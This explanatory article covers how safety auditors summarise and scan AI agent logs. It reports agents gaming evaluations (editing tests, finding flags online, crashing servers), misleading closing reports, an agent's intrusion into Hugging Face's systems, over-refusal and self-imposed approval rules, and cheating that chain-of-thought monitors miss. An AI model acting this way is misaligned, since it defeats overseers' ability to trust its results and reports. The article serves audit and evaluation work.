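# Summarising and checking AI agent logs in safety audits

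## What an agent's log contains and what a summary changes

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser. While an agent works, the software around it writes a log of what happens. A safety audit consists largely of reading that log for harmful actions, cheating on tests, and gaps between what the agent did and what it reported. The log is often far too long to read in full, so auditors work from summaries written by people, other models or the agents themselves. The quality of the audit therefore depends on how accurately those summaries reflect the log.

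The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. A tool call is a request by the model to run a command or use a service. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. Some agents start sub-agents that each do part of the work. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A log is any record that software writes while a system runs, and a transcript is the log of one agent run.

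### What a transcript holds

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. They made this division for benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known solutions, but most of it also applies to agents in real-world use.

The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, including the task instructions and any constraints, the list of tools, the conditions under which the run stops, and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the task). An auditor can have trouble working out exactly what text the agent received, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that provides the model each supply part of it.

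Execution is a loop of steps. At each step the model writes some text, often including reasoning, and usually makes a tool call, which returns an output or an error message before the next step begins. A run may take a few steps or thousands, and sometimes several sub-agents work at once. Kirgis and colleagues emphasise the reasoning because signs of intent often appear there before the agent acts. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same answer as one that never considered it.

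The outputs are the agent's final submission and its grading. A grader may compare the submission with a stored answer, run software tests on it, or ask another model to judge it. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, its rubric (the written rules for the decision) and its decision, since a faulty grader can mark good work as a failure. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents play airline customer service staff. These problems were in the grading, the database, the instructions, or an answer key that conflicted with the airline's written policy. When they left out the flawed tasks, the average share of tasks solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models.

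In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also look for timing data, cost data and records of what the agent was authorised to do. They warn that a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence. For example, an auditor who has every command an agent ran, but no record of what it was allowed to run, cannot tell which commands broke a rule. Running the steps again requires the saved model and its environment as well as a full transcript.

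### Why auditors summarise at all

In July 2026 an agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic write-up, which covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover" between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an animated replay of the attack, gives the total as 17,613.

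Reading one action a minute, a person would need about 294 hours to get through all 17,613 actions, or nearly 37 eight-hour working days. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* also calculates that this would take a little over twelve days without a break. The agent averaged about 2.7 actions a minute over the period, so a reader who started when the agent did would have fallen further behind every hour.

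One minute per action is an assumption. A reader can skip a repeated file listing in a second, while a long script and its output may take 15 minutes. Grouping helps somewhat, but the roughly 6,280 clusters into which Hugging Face sorted the actions would still take more than four days of continuous reading at a minute each. A cluster is also already a summary, because someone or something has decided which actions belong together.

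According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face used analysis agents, which read and summarise other agents' records, to go through the whole action log. This took hours, where the job would usually take days.

### Four kinds of summary

Auditors meet four kinds of summary, and they differ in who writes them and what the writer had to go on.

The most common summary of an agent's log is the agent's own closing report, which is often the only one a user reads. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents, with 355,942 tool calls, about 61 per session. In their closing reports, the agents mentioned roughly one action in eleven, and someone who had only the report could reconstruct about 20% of what the log recorded. Both figures were much the same whether or not people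 later had to correct the agent's work, so a reader can't treat a sparse report as a sign that the work went badly.

A narrative is a prose account of a run, written by a person or a model that did not take part in it. The writer can work from the whole transcript and has no work of their own to defend, but still has to decide which events matter and how they connect.

Labels and counts leave out the sequence of events. An auditor defines one behaviour, and a scanner (a text search or a prompted model) marks each transcript for it. The usefulness of the resulting count depends on how well the scanner agrees with human labels. Kirgis and colleagues did this for τ-Bench Airline, counting the runs in which a simulated customer talked the agent into breaking company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo looked about equal on the benchmark's usual measure, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times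 as likely to give in, a difference that a narrative of one run could not have shown.

Outsiders see the published audit report and can seldom go back to the transcripts. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for example, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack under their own names. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to resist releasing logs because of privacy, trade secrets and contamination (the risk that benchmark answers leak into later training data). They propose redaction and restricted access to address these concerns.

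A published report may draw on several of these kinds of material. For example, it may contain a count that a scanner produced, beside a paragraph that an analysis agent wrote after reading, among other things, a closing report. A mistake in an early source can reach the published report even if no one along the way misreads their sources.

### Four ways a summary departs from its log

Every summary leaves something out. A closing report that omits ten of every eleven actions is not necessarily at fault, since most actions in most runs are routine, such as file listings. Whether an omission is harmful depends on what the reader wants to find out. An agent's actions alone may be enough to judge how capable it is, but a reader checking whether it cheated also needs its instructions.

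A summary can also mislead through its choice of examples, which is harder to spot because every example can be accurate. If an auditor quotes three alarming passages from 5,000 transcripts, the passages prove that the behaviour happened but are no evidence of how often. Vivid quotations still give most readers the impression that it was frequent. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a safety review looking for something like a deleted database may need only a handful of confirmed incidents, whereas a claim about how a behaviour relates to success or failure needs labels across the whole set.

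Interpreting a log adds something to the summary that no line of the log contains, usually a motive. Hugging Face's write-up, as Schneier on Security quotes it, describes the July intrusion as an attempt to cheat on an evaluation by stealing the benchmark's solutions. The company marked this as inference, with "we believe" and "as far as we were able to infer". Anyone who later shortens the account is likely to cut those hedges first, which would leave the motive stated as fact.

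*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses a model to compress coding runs into four fields: the goal, the context the agent explored, the edits it made, and an overview of its path. The prompt tells the model to describe observable actions and edits, and not to infer correctness or unobservable reasoning. This rule suits the paper's purpose of predicting benchmark scores efficiently, but an auditor can't follow it fully because an audit often has to decide whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. A workable approach for audits is to label inferences as such and keep them separate from the description of the agent's actions.

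An error is a statement that the log contradicts or does not support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work by Tang and colleagues in which agents' accounts of their own work claimed actions they never performed, success they never achieved, or wider coverage than they managed. Errors do more damage when the agent itself is the next reader. During a long run, an agent may replace its older messages with a summary and continue from that, which developers call compaction. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) compares such summaries with an event log and a separate list of what the agent may do. In one example, the agent turned a single rejection into a standing rule, which nobody had imposed, that it must seek approval. On fresh tasks, 1.2–2.4% of readable summaries contained an unsupported restriction and 0.1–1.3% an unsupported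 permission. The true rates could be higher, because the AI models used to confirm the cases were given only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged.

These departures are not sharply distinct, and evaluators do not always try to separate them. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) has people and a model rate narratives for faithfulness on a four-point scale, with a single rating covering unsupported claims, omissions and distortions of meaning. A low score gives an auditor reason to distrust the narrative but does not show where the problem is.

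### A worked example

The following log is invented. An agent has the job of correcting the discount calculation in an online shop's software, and an auditor summarises the run in two sentences:

> The agent changed the rounding in the discount code, ran the tests and dealt with the one that failed. By the end all twelve tests passed, and the grader marked the task a success.

| Line | Entry in the invented log | In the summary |
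|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task instruction: correct the discount calculation; finish when all tests pass | Dropped |
| 2 | Tool call: list the project's files. Output: 14 files | Dropped |
| 3 | Tool call: open the discount code | Dropped |
| 4 | Tool call: change how the discount code rounds prices | Kept |
| 5 | Tool call: run the tests. Output: 11 pass, 1 fails (the test expects 17.99, the code gives 18.00) | Kept |
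| 6 | Reasoning: the expected price may be out of date, and changing the test is quicker than tracing the rounding | Dropped |
| 7 | Tool call: open the test file | Dropped |
| 8 | Tool call: change the expected price in the test from 17.99 to 18.00 | Interpreted, as "dealt with" |
| 9 | Tool call: run the tests. Output: 12 pass | Kept |
| 10 | Tool call: delete a temporary file | Dropped |
| 11 | Closing report: all tests pass | Dropped |
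| 12 | Grader: runs the project's tests, 12 pass; decision: success | Kept |

Line 1 is the input, lines 2 to 10 are the execution, and lines 11 and 12 are the outputs. Nothing in the summary is false. The agent changed the rounding, it dealt with the failing test in a loose sense by altering it, and twelve tests passed. But a reader will conclude that the code now gives the price the shop wanted, and nothing in the log supports that. The code gave 18.00 both before and after the agent changed the test. The grader did not guard against this, because it ran the altered test.

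Length is not to blame. This version is slightly shorter:

> One of twelve tests failed, and the agent made it pass by changing the price the test expected. It then reported that all tests passed, without mentioning the change.

This summary leaves out the edit to the discount code and the grader's decision, but an auditor would still prefer it. The log is not enough to establish that the agent cheated. Line 6 gives some support for that conclusion, since the agent preferred the quicker route, but there it also expressed honest doubt about whether the test was right. The instruction in line 1 does not forbid changes to the tests, and if a system prompt did forbid them, that prompt is missing from this log. Kirgis and colleagues likewise argue that nobody can reliably classify reward hacking without the full set of instructions. Reward hacking is when an agent gets a good score by a route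 the designers did not intend.

The agent's closing report is harder to detect as misleading than an outright lie, because "all tests pass" was true when the agent wrote it. Tang and colleagues recommend linking such status reports to the commands the agent ran, the changes it made to files, and checks on the state of the system. Here the commands alone would have cleared the agent, since line 9 confirms its claim. Only the change to the test file shows that the report is misleading.

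A checker who sees only the request and the closing report cannot detect a fault that leaves both unchanged, and may not realise it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted a single fault into each. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A fairly small model that saw only the request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged the clean versions at the same rate, because their requests and replies were identical, so it had not detected any of the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. The support desk was scripted and its correct behaviour was known exactly, so checking each step may not work as well on a log of 17,613 actions.

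## Counting and flagging behaviour across thousands of transcripts

Mohammadi's model could check every step because the runs were short and followed a script. An organisation that tests many models on many tasks collects thousands of long transcripts and has no script to compare them with. It usually asks one narrow question about each transcript, such as whether the agent refused the task, and adds up the answers. Government testers in Britain and the United States have published three such counts since October 2025. The figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted as a case and how they checked each one.

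### The refusals behind a pass rate

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described how its staff reviewed 6,390 transcripts from their own cybersecurity tests. Nine models had each made ten attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to get past a practice system's defences and find a hidden string of text, the flag. Agents could run commands and Python code, take compiled programs apart, and submit unlimited guesses at the flag. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI withheld the names of the models and their two developers. It labelled one developer's models A1 to A4 and the other's B1 to B5, numbered from oldest to newest.

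The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in its ten attempts. To check whether pass rates like this reflected ability, the staff first read a sample of failed transcripts from ten of the tasks. Some models refused outright. Others worked for a while, then stopped and told the user that the task was impossible or asked for help, which AISI calls a soft refusal. The models also failed in different ways, with A4 switching back and forth between approaches, B1 getting stuck repeating the same tool calls, and B2 and B3 becoming long-winded and incoherent.

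Next, the staff measured the transcripts without reading them. Most had between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of B4's had around 800. In those, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which B4 had typically entered into the tool for submitting flags. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. The pass rate counted these refusals as failures to solve the task, although B4 had never tried. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused.

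The message counts also showed that B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold expected a call in almost every one. Each time a model didn't call a tool, the scaffold inserted a standard prompt telling it to carry on, and these prompts cluttered the context window. The tools themselves seem to have worked, since every model successfully called each of them at least once and very few calls failed to parse. Different instructions might have led the models to call tools more often. Settings could also fail without warning. The staff had set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but developer A's models hardly used it.

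The staff first searched the text for keywords. The phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and 31% of B5's contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. Soft refusals have no fixed wording, so AISI used GPT-4.1 to check for a given statement or its equivalent, for example that the task can't be solved with the information provided. It scanned one message at a time because scanning whole transcripts had been less reliable. Scanning ten failed attempts from each model cost about £30 per statement. Statements of giving up, or of handing the work back to the user, appeared in 20–60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3.

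The two methods measure refusals in B5 differently, so their results may be compatible. The keyword search found at least one match in a tenth of its transcripts, while the GPT-4.1 scan flagged almost none of the messages in a much smaller sample. One refusal in a transcript of 400 messages would count fully towards the first figure and barely affect the second.

Both figures also omit the order of events, which a timeline of a single run would show. An agent that refuses at once and one that gives up after 300 messages can produce the same count. The staff recovered some of the order by plotting message lengths along ten failed runs per model. For A1, B2 and B3, long messages became more common as a run went on and tended to appear where tool calls stopped. The scan also did not cover tool calls or reasoning. GPT-4.1 was also prompted to mark a statement as present even if the same message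 contradicted it, so an agent that declared a task hopeless and then thought of another approach would still have counted as giving up. The staff checked the scanner by reviewing some of its positive and negative results, and AISI acknowledged that a statistical check would have been better.

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the same work, states that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another set off the provider's policy detector in 30%. In the full study, both figures are for B5. The shorter account also omits B4's 30% refusal rate, the most serious fault the staff found, so its readers would take 10% to be the highest refusal rate.

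### CAISI's search for cheating

Refusals were common enough for a few keywords to find many of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government standards agency NIST, searched its old test transcripts for cheating, which is rarer. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the results in late 2025, define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluators meant to measure and how they built the test. The definition leaves out the model's intentions because, as CAISI's *Background* explains, a score gained through a loophole misleads the evaluator whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. This definition also makes the search easier, because a reviewer has to know the intended solution but does not have to guess at motives.

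CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes using three different models as reviewers. Each received the transcript, the original grader's score, the intended solution, and a rubric of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The rubric gave examples of what to include and what to leave out, with an "other" category for anything new. For each category that applied, a reviewer returned a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the messages a person could check. CAISI averaged the confidence across the three reviewers and reported cases with an average of 5 or more.

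CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recounts the early mistakes that led to much of this design. The reviewers struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so the staff gave them the result. The reviewers also raised false alarms about legitimate solutions until the staff supplied the intended ones. CAISI began with "overzealous" reviewers, for example by asking them to flag any internet search, because people can discard false alarms but can't recover a type of behaviour that no reviewer flags. When reviewers disagreed, the staff looked for unclear rules in the rubric. They kept the labels from human review to test later versions against.

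The search covered three benchmarks: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges; SWE-bench Verified, in which agents must fix real bugs in open-source software; and CVE-Bench, in which they must exploit a known vulnerability. People then reviewed every case of successful cheating before CAISI reported it.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of logs, as a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
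| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

These percentages pool several models. The 0.2% comes from five runs, all by OpenAI's o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its own rate was 1% and the other four models' rate was zero. The CVE-Bench figure depends partly on how the test was built, since a few of its 15 tasks had loopholes that several models found. CAISI warned against reading the results as absolute claims about any model and noted that its tool could have missed cases.

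The percentages leave out unsuccessful attempts, which appeared to be much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried to guess the flag on at least one task, and no guess succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, as the agent did in the invented shop log, but the benchmark's grader restored the original tests before marking the work. An auditor can leave out failed attempts when checking whether cheating has inflated the scores, but would need to count them when checking whether agents follow their instructions.

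### Counting attempts as well as successes

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports such a count. It defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that the agent takes as a shortcut to the goal. Another language model, used as a monitor, read the reasoning and actions in each run of the institute's cyber tests and labelled both the run as a whole and its individual actions.

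All five models in the analysis cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The gap between these rates and CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench does not show that cheating rose sharply within a year, because the British count includes failed attempts and comes from different tasks with different rules.

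The ranking of the models is also partly uncertain. With 475 independent runs, a measured rate of 14.1% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the order of the three GPT models could be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably too large to be due to chance. Repeated runs on the same task are not really independent, so the actual margins are wider.

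AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also ran the monitor on cheating cases that people had already found, to estimate how many it missed, but the post contains no figure for this. Cases that people have already found may be easier to spot than the rest, which would make the estimate too low. AISI presents its rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases, but they are lower bounds only if the missed cases outnumber the remaining false alarms. The post does not mention anyone confirming every flagged run. CAISI's lower bounds are firmer because people had confirmed each success.

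The institute also tried simpler ways to detect cheating. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading only the chain of thought would also have missed many cases. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of its cheating cases, and that Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, wrote no reasoning in 87% of its own. A scanner for cheating therefore has to read the tool calls as well.

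### From a question to a scanner

Each of these teams worked out its own procedure as it went along. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines such experience into a single procedure. Its authors come from several organisations, including both government institutes and METR, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* confirms that lessons from its search for cheating went into the paper. The paper's examples use Inspect Scout, an open-source program that the British institute built with the company Meridian Labs. The program runs scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists some of the program's ready-made scanners, which look for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and calls to unavailable commands.

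The seven steps are:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Put the logs into a database.
3. Explore them.
4. Refine the question.
5. Develop a scanner.
6. Validate it.
7. Use the results.

Dubois and colleagues follow one case through all seven. They had run agents on Cybench and got unexpectedly low scores, so they wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked properly.

They removed empty and incomplete runs when preparing the database. That suits a check on scores, but an auditor looking for sabotage should probably keep the incomplete runs, since the agent's own actions may have cut them short. For the exploration, they recommend reading some transcripts in full and selecting others by features such as hitting a limit or succeeding in suspiciously few steps. In the Cybench transcripts, they saw agents calling key steps "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. They then narrowed their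 question from whether the evaluation worked to one about refusals.

A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed some refusals, because models phrase them in many ways. Dubois and colleagues therefore wrote a scanner that uses a language model to sort transcripts into four categories: the agent made an honest attempt, refused at some point but still made real progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused persistently and never tried. The right unit to scan depends on the behaviour. This scanner reads whole transcripts because an agent can refuse early and comply later, which the British institute's message-by-message scan could not have identified from any single message. That scan did better at finding particular statements.

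Model scanners also make mistakes that a keyword search can't. Some of the scanners in the Cybench example started working on the cyber task instead of grading it, until the prompt made their job clearer. Scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues advise making the scanner cite the relevant passage, which reduces these errors and lets a person check each claim quickly. The analysis tool Docent likewise links its claims to passages in the log.

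### Checking a scanner against people

Precision and recall measure how well a scanner works. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that show the behaviour, and recall is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flags. Calculating either one requires human labels, which are people's decisions about whether each transcript in a set shows the behaviour.

Dubois and colleagues choose which transcripts people will label after a first run of the scanner. They take some from every category it can assign, from both successful and failed runs, and from cases where the scanner was unsure. If the scanner only reports what it finds, people must also label some of the transcripts it did not flag. One careful person is enough for a factual matter, such as whether a tool call returned an error. Judgements such as whether a message is harmful need several people, because they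 will disagree. Labellers should not know the scanner's answer or the result the researcher hopes for, and researchers who label transcripts themselves should see them in random order.

Competent reviewers can disagree about the same tasks, as Kirgis and colleagues found with τ-Bench Airline, a customer service benchmark. They had checked all 50 tasks for faults when they discovered that a team at Amazon had done the same. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, or 82%. But each had judged about half of the tasks faulty, so they would have agreed on about 25 by chance. Of the 25 further agreements that were possible, the teams reached 16, or 64%. This corrected figure is called Cohen's kappa, and related measures exist for larger groups of annotators.

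Disagreement between human labellers limits how closely a scanner can be expected to match their labels. Measured against the labels of Kirgis and colleagues, the Amazon team had a precision of 83% and a recall of 80%, so a scanner with those scores would have done as well as a second group of human experts. A scanner that matched one team perfectly would still disagree with the other on nine tasks. Dubois and colleagues suggest studying the disagreements, which often reveal an ambiguous category in the rubric, and then combining the labels by majority vote or with a statistical model that allows for each person's bias.

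A scanner can also look better than it is if people test it on the transcripts they used to write it. Suppose someone reads ten of the scanner's mistakes and adds a rule to the rubric for each one. The score on those ten will rise even if the rules are useless elsewhere. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want the final check to use held-out transcripts, which weren't used to write the rubric.

The refusal example in the seven-step paper does not meet this standard. One researcher labelled the validation set, and the scanner scored 0.998 against those labels on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. While reviewing these results, Dubois and colleagues noticed agents that dropped a task by claiming it was unsolvable, and they widened the category of indirect refusals to include them. They then compared the revised scanner with the same validation set, so the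 second comparison isn't an independent test, and the 0.998 applies only to the earlier version. It is also unclear which model earned that score, because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but credits the result to Sonnet 4. The paper itself advises validating again after a change of model.

### Precision and recall in numbers

Even a scanner with good scores can mislead when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts, 50 of which show the behaviour. The scanner has 80% recall and wrongly flags 2% of the clean transcripts.

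| | Shows the behaviour | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 199 | 239 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The scanner finds 40 cases and misses 10. There are so many clean transcripts that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces 199 false flags, so only 40 of the 239 flags are correct, a precision of about 17%. Accuracy, the share of all transcripts that the scanner labels correctly, is nearly 98%, but it is almost useless to the auditor because a scanner that never flagged anything would reach 99.5%. Publishing the raw number of flags would be worse, since it would imply that 2.4% of runs show the behaviour when the true figure is 0.5%.

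Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is in the test set. If the auditor tested this scanner on 50 transcripts with the behaviour and 50 without, it would find 40 cases and raise one false flag, and its precision would appear to be 98%. Balanced sets contain enough cases of a rare behaviour to measure recall, but the auditor has to recalculate precision for the real proportions or measure it separately on a sample of flagged transcripts.

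Reading all 239 flagged transcripts would remove the false flags but would not reveal the 10 misses, which are among the 9,761 transcripts that nobody has opened. If the auditor reads a random 300 of those, the chance that the sample contains at least one miss is about 27%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 2,500.

So an auditor who reads 300 unflagged transcripts will most likely find nothing. That result shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the scanner works. One percent of 9,761 is about 97 transcripts, and if the scanner missed that many, it found only 40 of 137 cases, a recall of 29%. The auditor can narrow the range of possible recall by searching where misses are more likely. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and having people label what it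 flags. They also suggest running different methods side by side and reading the transcripts for which the results differ.

### Which error matters more

A looser scanner usually finds more cases but also raises more false flags. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the purpose of the review, according to Kirgis and colleagues. In a search for something as rare as a deleted database, a person can quickly confirm or dismiss each flag, so reviewers should worry most about missed cases.

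Suppose a looser version of the scanner above catches 48 of the 50 cases but wrongly flags 10% of the clean transcripts. It raises 995 false flags, so people have 1,043 transcripts to read instead of 239. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 261 hours instead of 60. Finding the eight extra cases takes roughly 200 more hours of reading, which may be well worth it if each case is a deleted database. It would be a poor use of time if the auditor only wanted a rough idea of how often agents refuse.

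False flags do more damage when the aim is to compare models. If one model shows the behaviour in 0.5% of runs and another in 1%, the stricter scanner will flag 2.4% of the first model's runs and 2.8% of the second's. The second model's flagged rate is then only about a sixth higher than the first's, although it shows the behaviour twice as often.

To assess whether a behaviour affects results, Kirgis and colleagues advise first comparing how common it is in successful and failed runs. For example, if nearly all the cheating happened in failed runs, it can't have inflated the score by much. They then advise calculating a risk ratio, which is the success rate of runs with the behaviour divided by the success rate of runs without it. They warn against treating that ratio as evidence of cause and effect unless an experiment supports it.

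In their own study of τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues examined whether the benchmark understated what agents can do. Its main score is strict because it requires success on all five attempts, and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on average has only about a one in three chance of doing that. They began with tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a fault in the test. They used these tasks to write a rubric, which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then applied to failed runs using the transcript, the airline's policy and the answer key. Under the rubric, a failure was attributed to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably met the customer's request, and a flaw in the task best explained the failure.

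The researchers then checked every task by hand. Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The two models had high recall but much lower precision when compared with these manual labels.

| Judge | Tasks flagged | Really faulty | Faulty tasks missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
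| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 2 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 1 | 73% | 96% |

False flags were the greater danger here, because every flagged task would drop out of the score. Relying on GPT-5 alone would have removed 35 of the 50 tasks, including 12 sound ones. The manual check prevented that, but it came after the models had produced their first labels. People who know a scanner's answer may lean towards it, so the real agreement could be somewhat lower than the table shows.

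Kirgis and colleagues claim that the benchmark had understated success on all five attempts by nearly 50%. They base this on the average score, which rose from 20.8% to 40.0% without the faulty tasks. The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the removed tasks, which fits the diagnosis that those tasks were close to impossible to pass reliably. However, the rubric required the models to stop checking a run as soon as they saw that it had passed, so the only grading errors they could find were in runs that had failed. If the grader also passed bad work, the corrected score of 40.0% is too high.

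## How Docent ties each claim to a passage in the log

Kirgis and colleagues could check every verdict by hand because their benchmark had only 50 tasks. An auditor with thousands of transcripts needs a faster way to find the lines a claim is based on, especially since a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Docent, an analysis program from the research organisation Transluce, has language models read the transcripts and cite passages to support their claims. A reader can click a citation to see the passage in context in the log.

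### From a question to a report

The auditor first types a question to a coding agent such as Claude Code, for example whether the agents in the logs try to open files that don't exist, and why. The coding agent, acting as an analysis agent, writes a short Python script for Docent to run. Transluce explains in Docent's documentation how such a script works.

First, a database query selects runs by recorded details such as the model, the task or the score, and returns them as a table. The same query on the same data always gives the same table, so a second auditor can repeat this step exactly.

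Docent then makes a separate language model call for each row of the table, inserting that row's transcript into a prompt that contains the question. The model answers in prose or in fixed fields, such as a score with an explanation.

Another query gathers all 100 answers into a single row so that a model can group them in one more call, for example by the cause of the missing files. If a group is too broad to be useful, the auditor can have Docent divide it again. Finally, the coding agent writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim.

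### Where the link to the log breaks

According to Transluce's documentation, a step can cite only the items passed directly into it, not the items that earlier steps cited.

Suppose an auditor asks how coding agents deal with failing tests and has 100 transcripts, including the invented log of the online shop. A model reads that log and writes, "The agent dealt with the failing test", citing line 8, where the agent changed the price the test expected. The grouping call then receives only the 100 summaries. It writes, "Agents usually resolved failing tests themselves", and cites the shop summary as an example. A reader who clicks on that citation finds a summary that agrees with the sentence, and would have to open the summary's own citation to discover that the agent had changed the test.

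Docent keeps the results of every step, so a reader can still trace a claim back to the log, but has to do so separately for each summary that supports it. Tracing the claim also won't reveal anything the first model left out, because neither step cites the missing passage.

The word "usually" is a separate problem, because the grouping model wrote it when no query had counted the cases. For a more reliable result, the auditor can use Docent to turn the proposed groups into a fixed list of labels, have a model reread each transcript and choose from the list, and then count the labels with a query. This takes another 100 model calls, but each label comes from a model that has read the transcript and can cite it.

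### Reviewing an analysis before it runs

A coding agent that writes the analysis can introduce errors before any model reads a transcript. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) lists three such mistakes: parsing the data incorrectly, making unjustified assumptions, and choosing examples that fit a misleading story. None of them is apparent in the finished report, and the decisions that caused them may be anywhere in hundreds of lines of the coding agent's own log, which the auditor therefore also has to check.

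Analysis Plans, which Transluce released in June 2026, reduce that log to the steps that matter. When the script runs, Docent works out which steps depend on which and displays them as a plan before calling the models. The auditor can approve each reading step in the plan. For a query, the auditor sees the code and the resulting table, so missing or misread data should be visible. For a reading step, the auditor sees the full prompt, the inputs, and the fields the model must fill in. Assumptions, such as what counts as cheating, have to appear in that prompt. The results table has a row for every run, which makes it easier to tell whether the examples in a report are typical.

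Transluce demonstrated this on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that measures how many recent code changes from GitHub an agent can reproduce. It asked Claude Code to look for cheating. The plan had only two steps:

1. Select 200 runs that the benchmark had marked as solved.
2. Have GPT-5.5 read each run, score it from 1 to 10 for suspicious behaviour, and explain the score with citations.

Transluce found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes. Because the model read the transcripts themselves, its citations lead directly to the log.

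The plan also shows the limits of the search. The search covers only solved runs, so it leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed. By default, a reading model receives no recorded details about a run beyond the transcript, so an auditor should check whether the prompt includes the intended solutions, which CAISI's reviewers had needed. Suspicion scores can give a rate of cheating only after someone has chosen a cut-off and measured the scanner's precision and recall.

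All of this depends on a person reading the plan, but Docent can approve steps automatically, and two of the sample prompts in its documentation tell the agent to do so. A script may also process results between steps in ordinary Python, which is neither a query nor a reading step, so a careful reviewer should probably read the script too.

### Timeouts on Terminal-Bench

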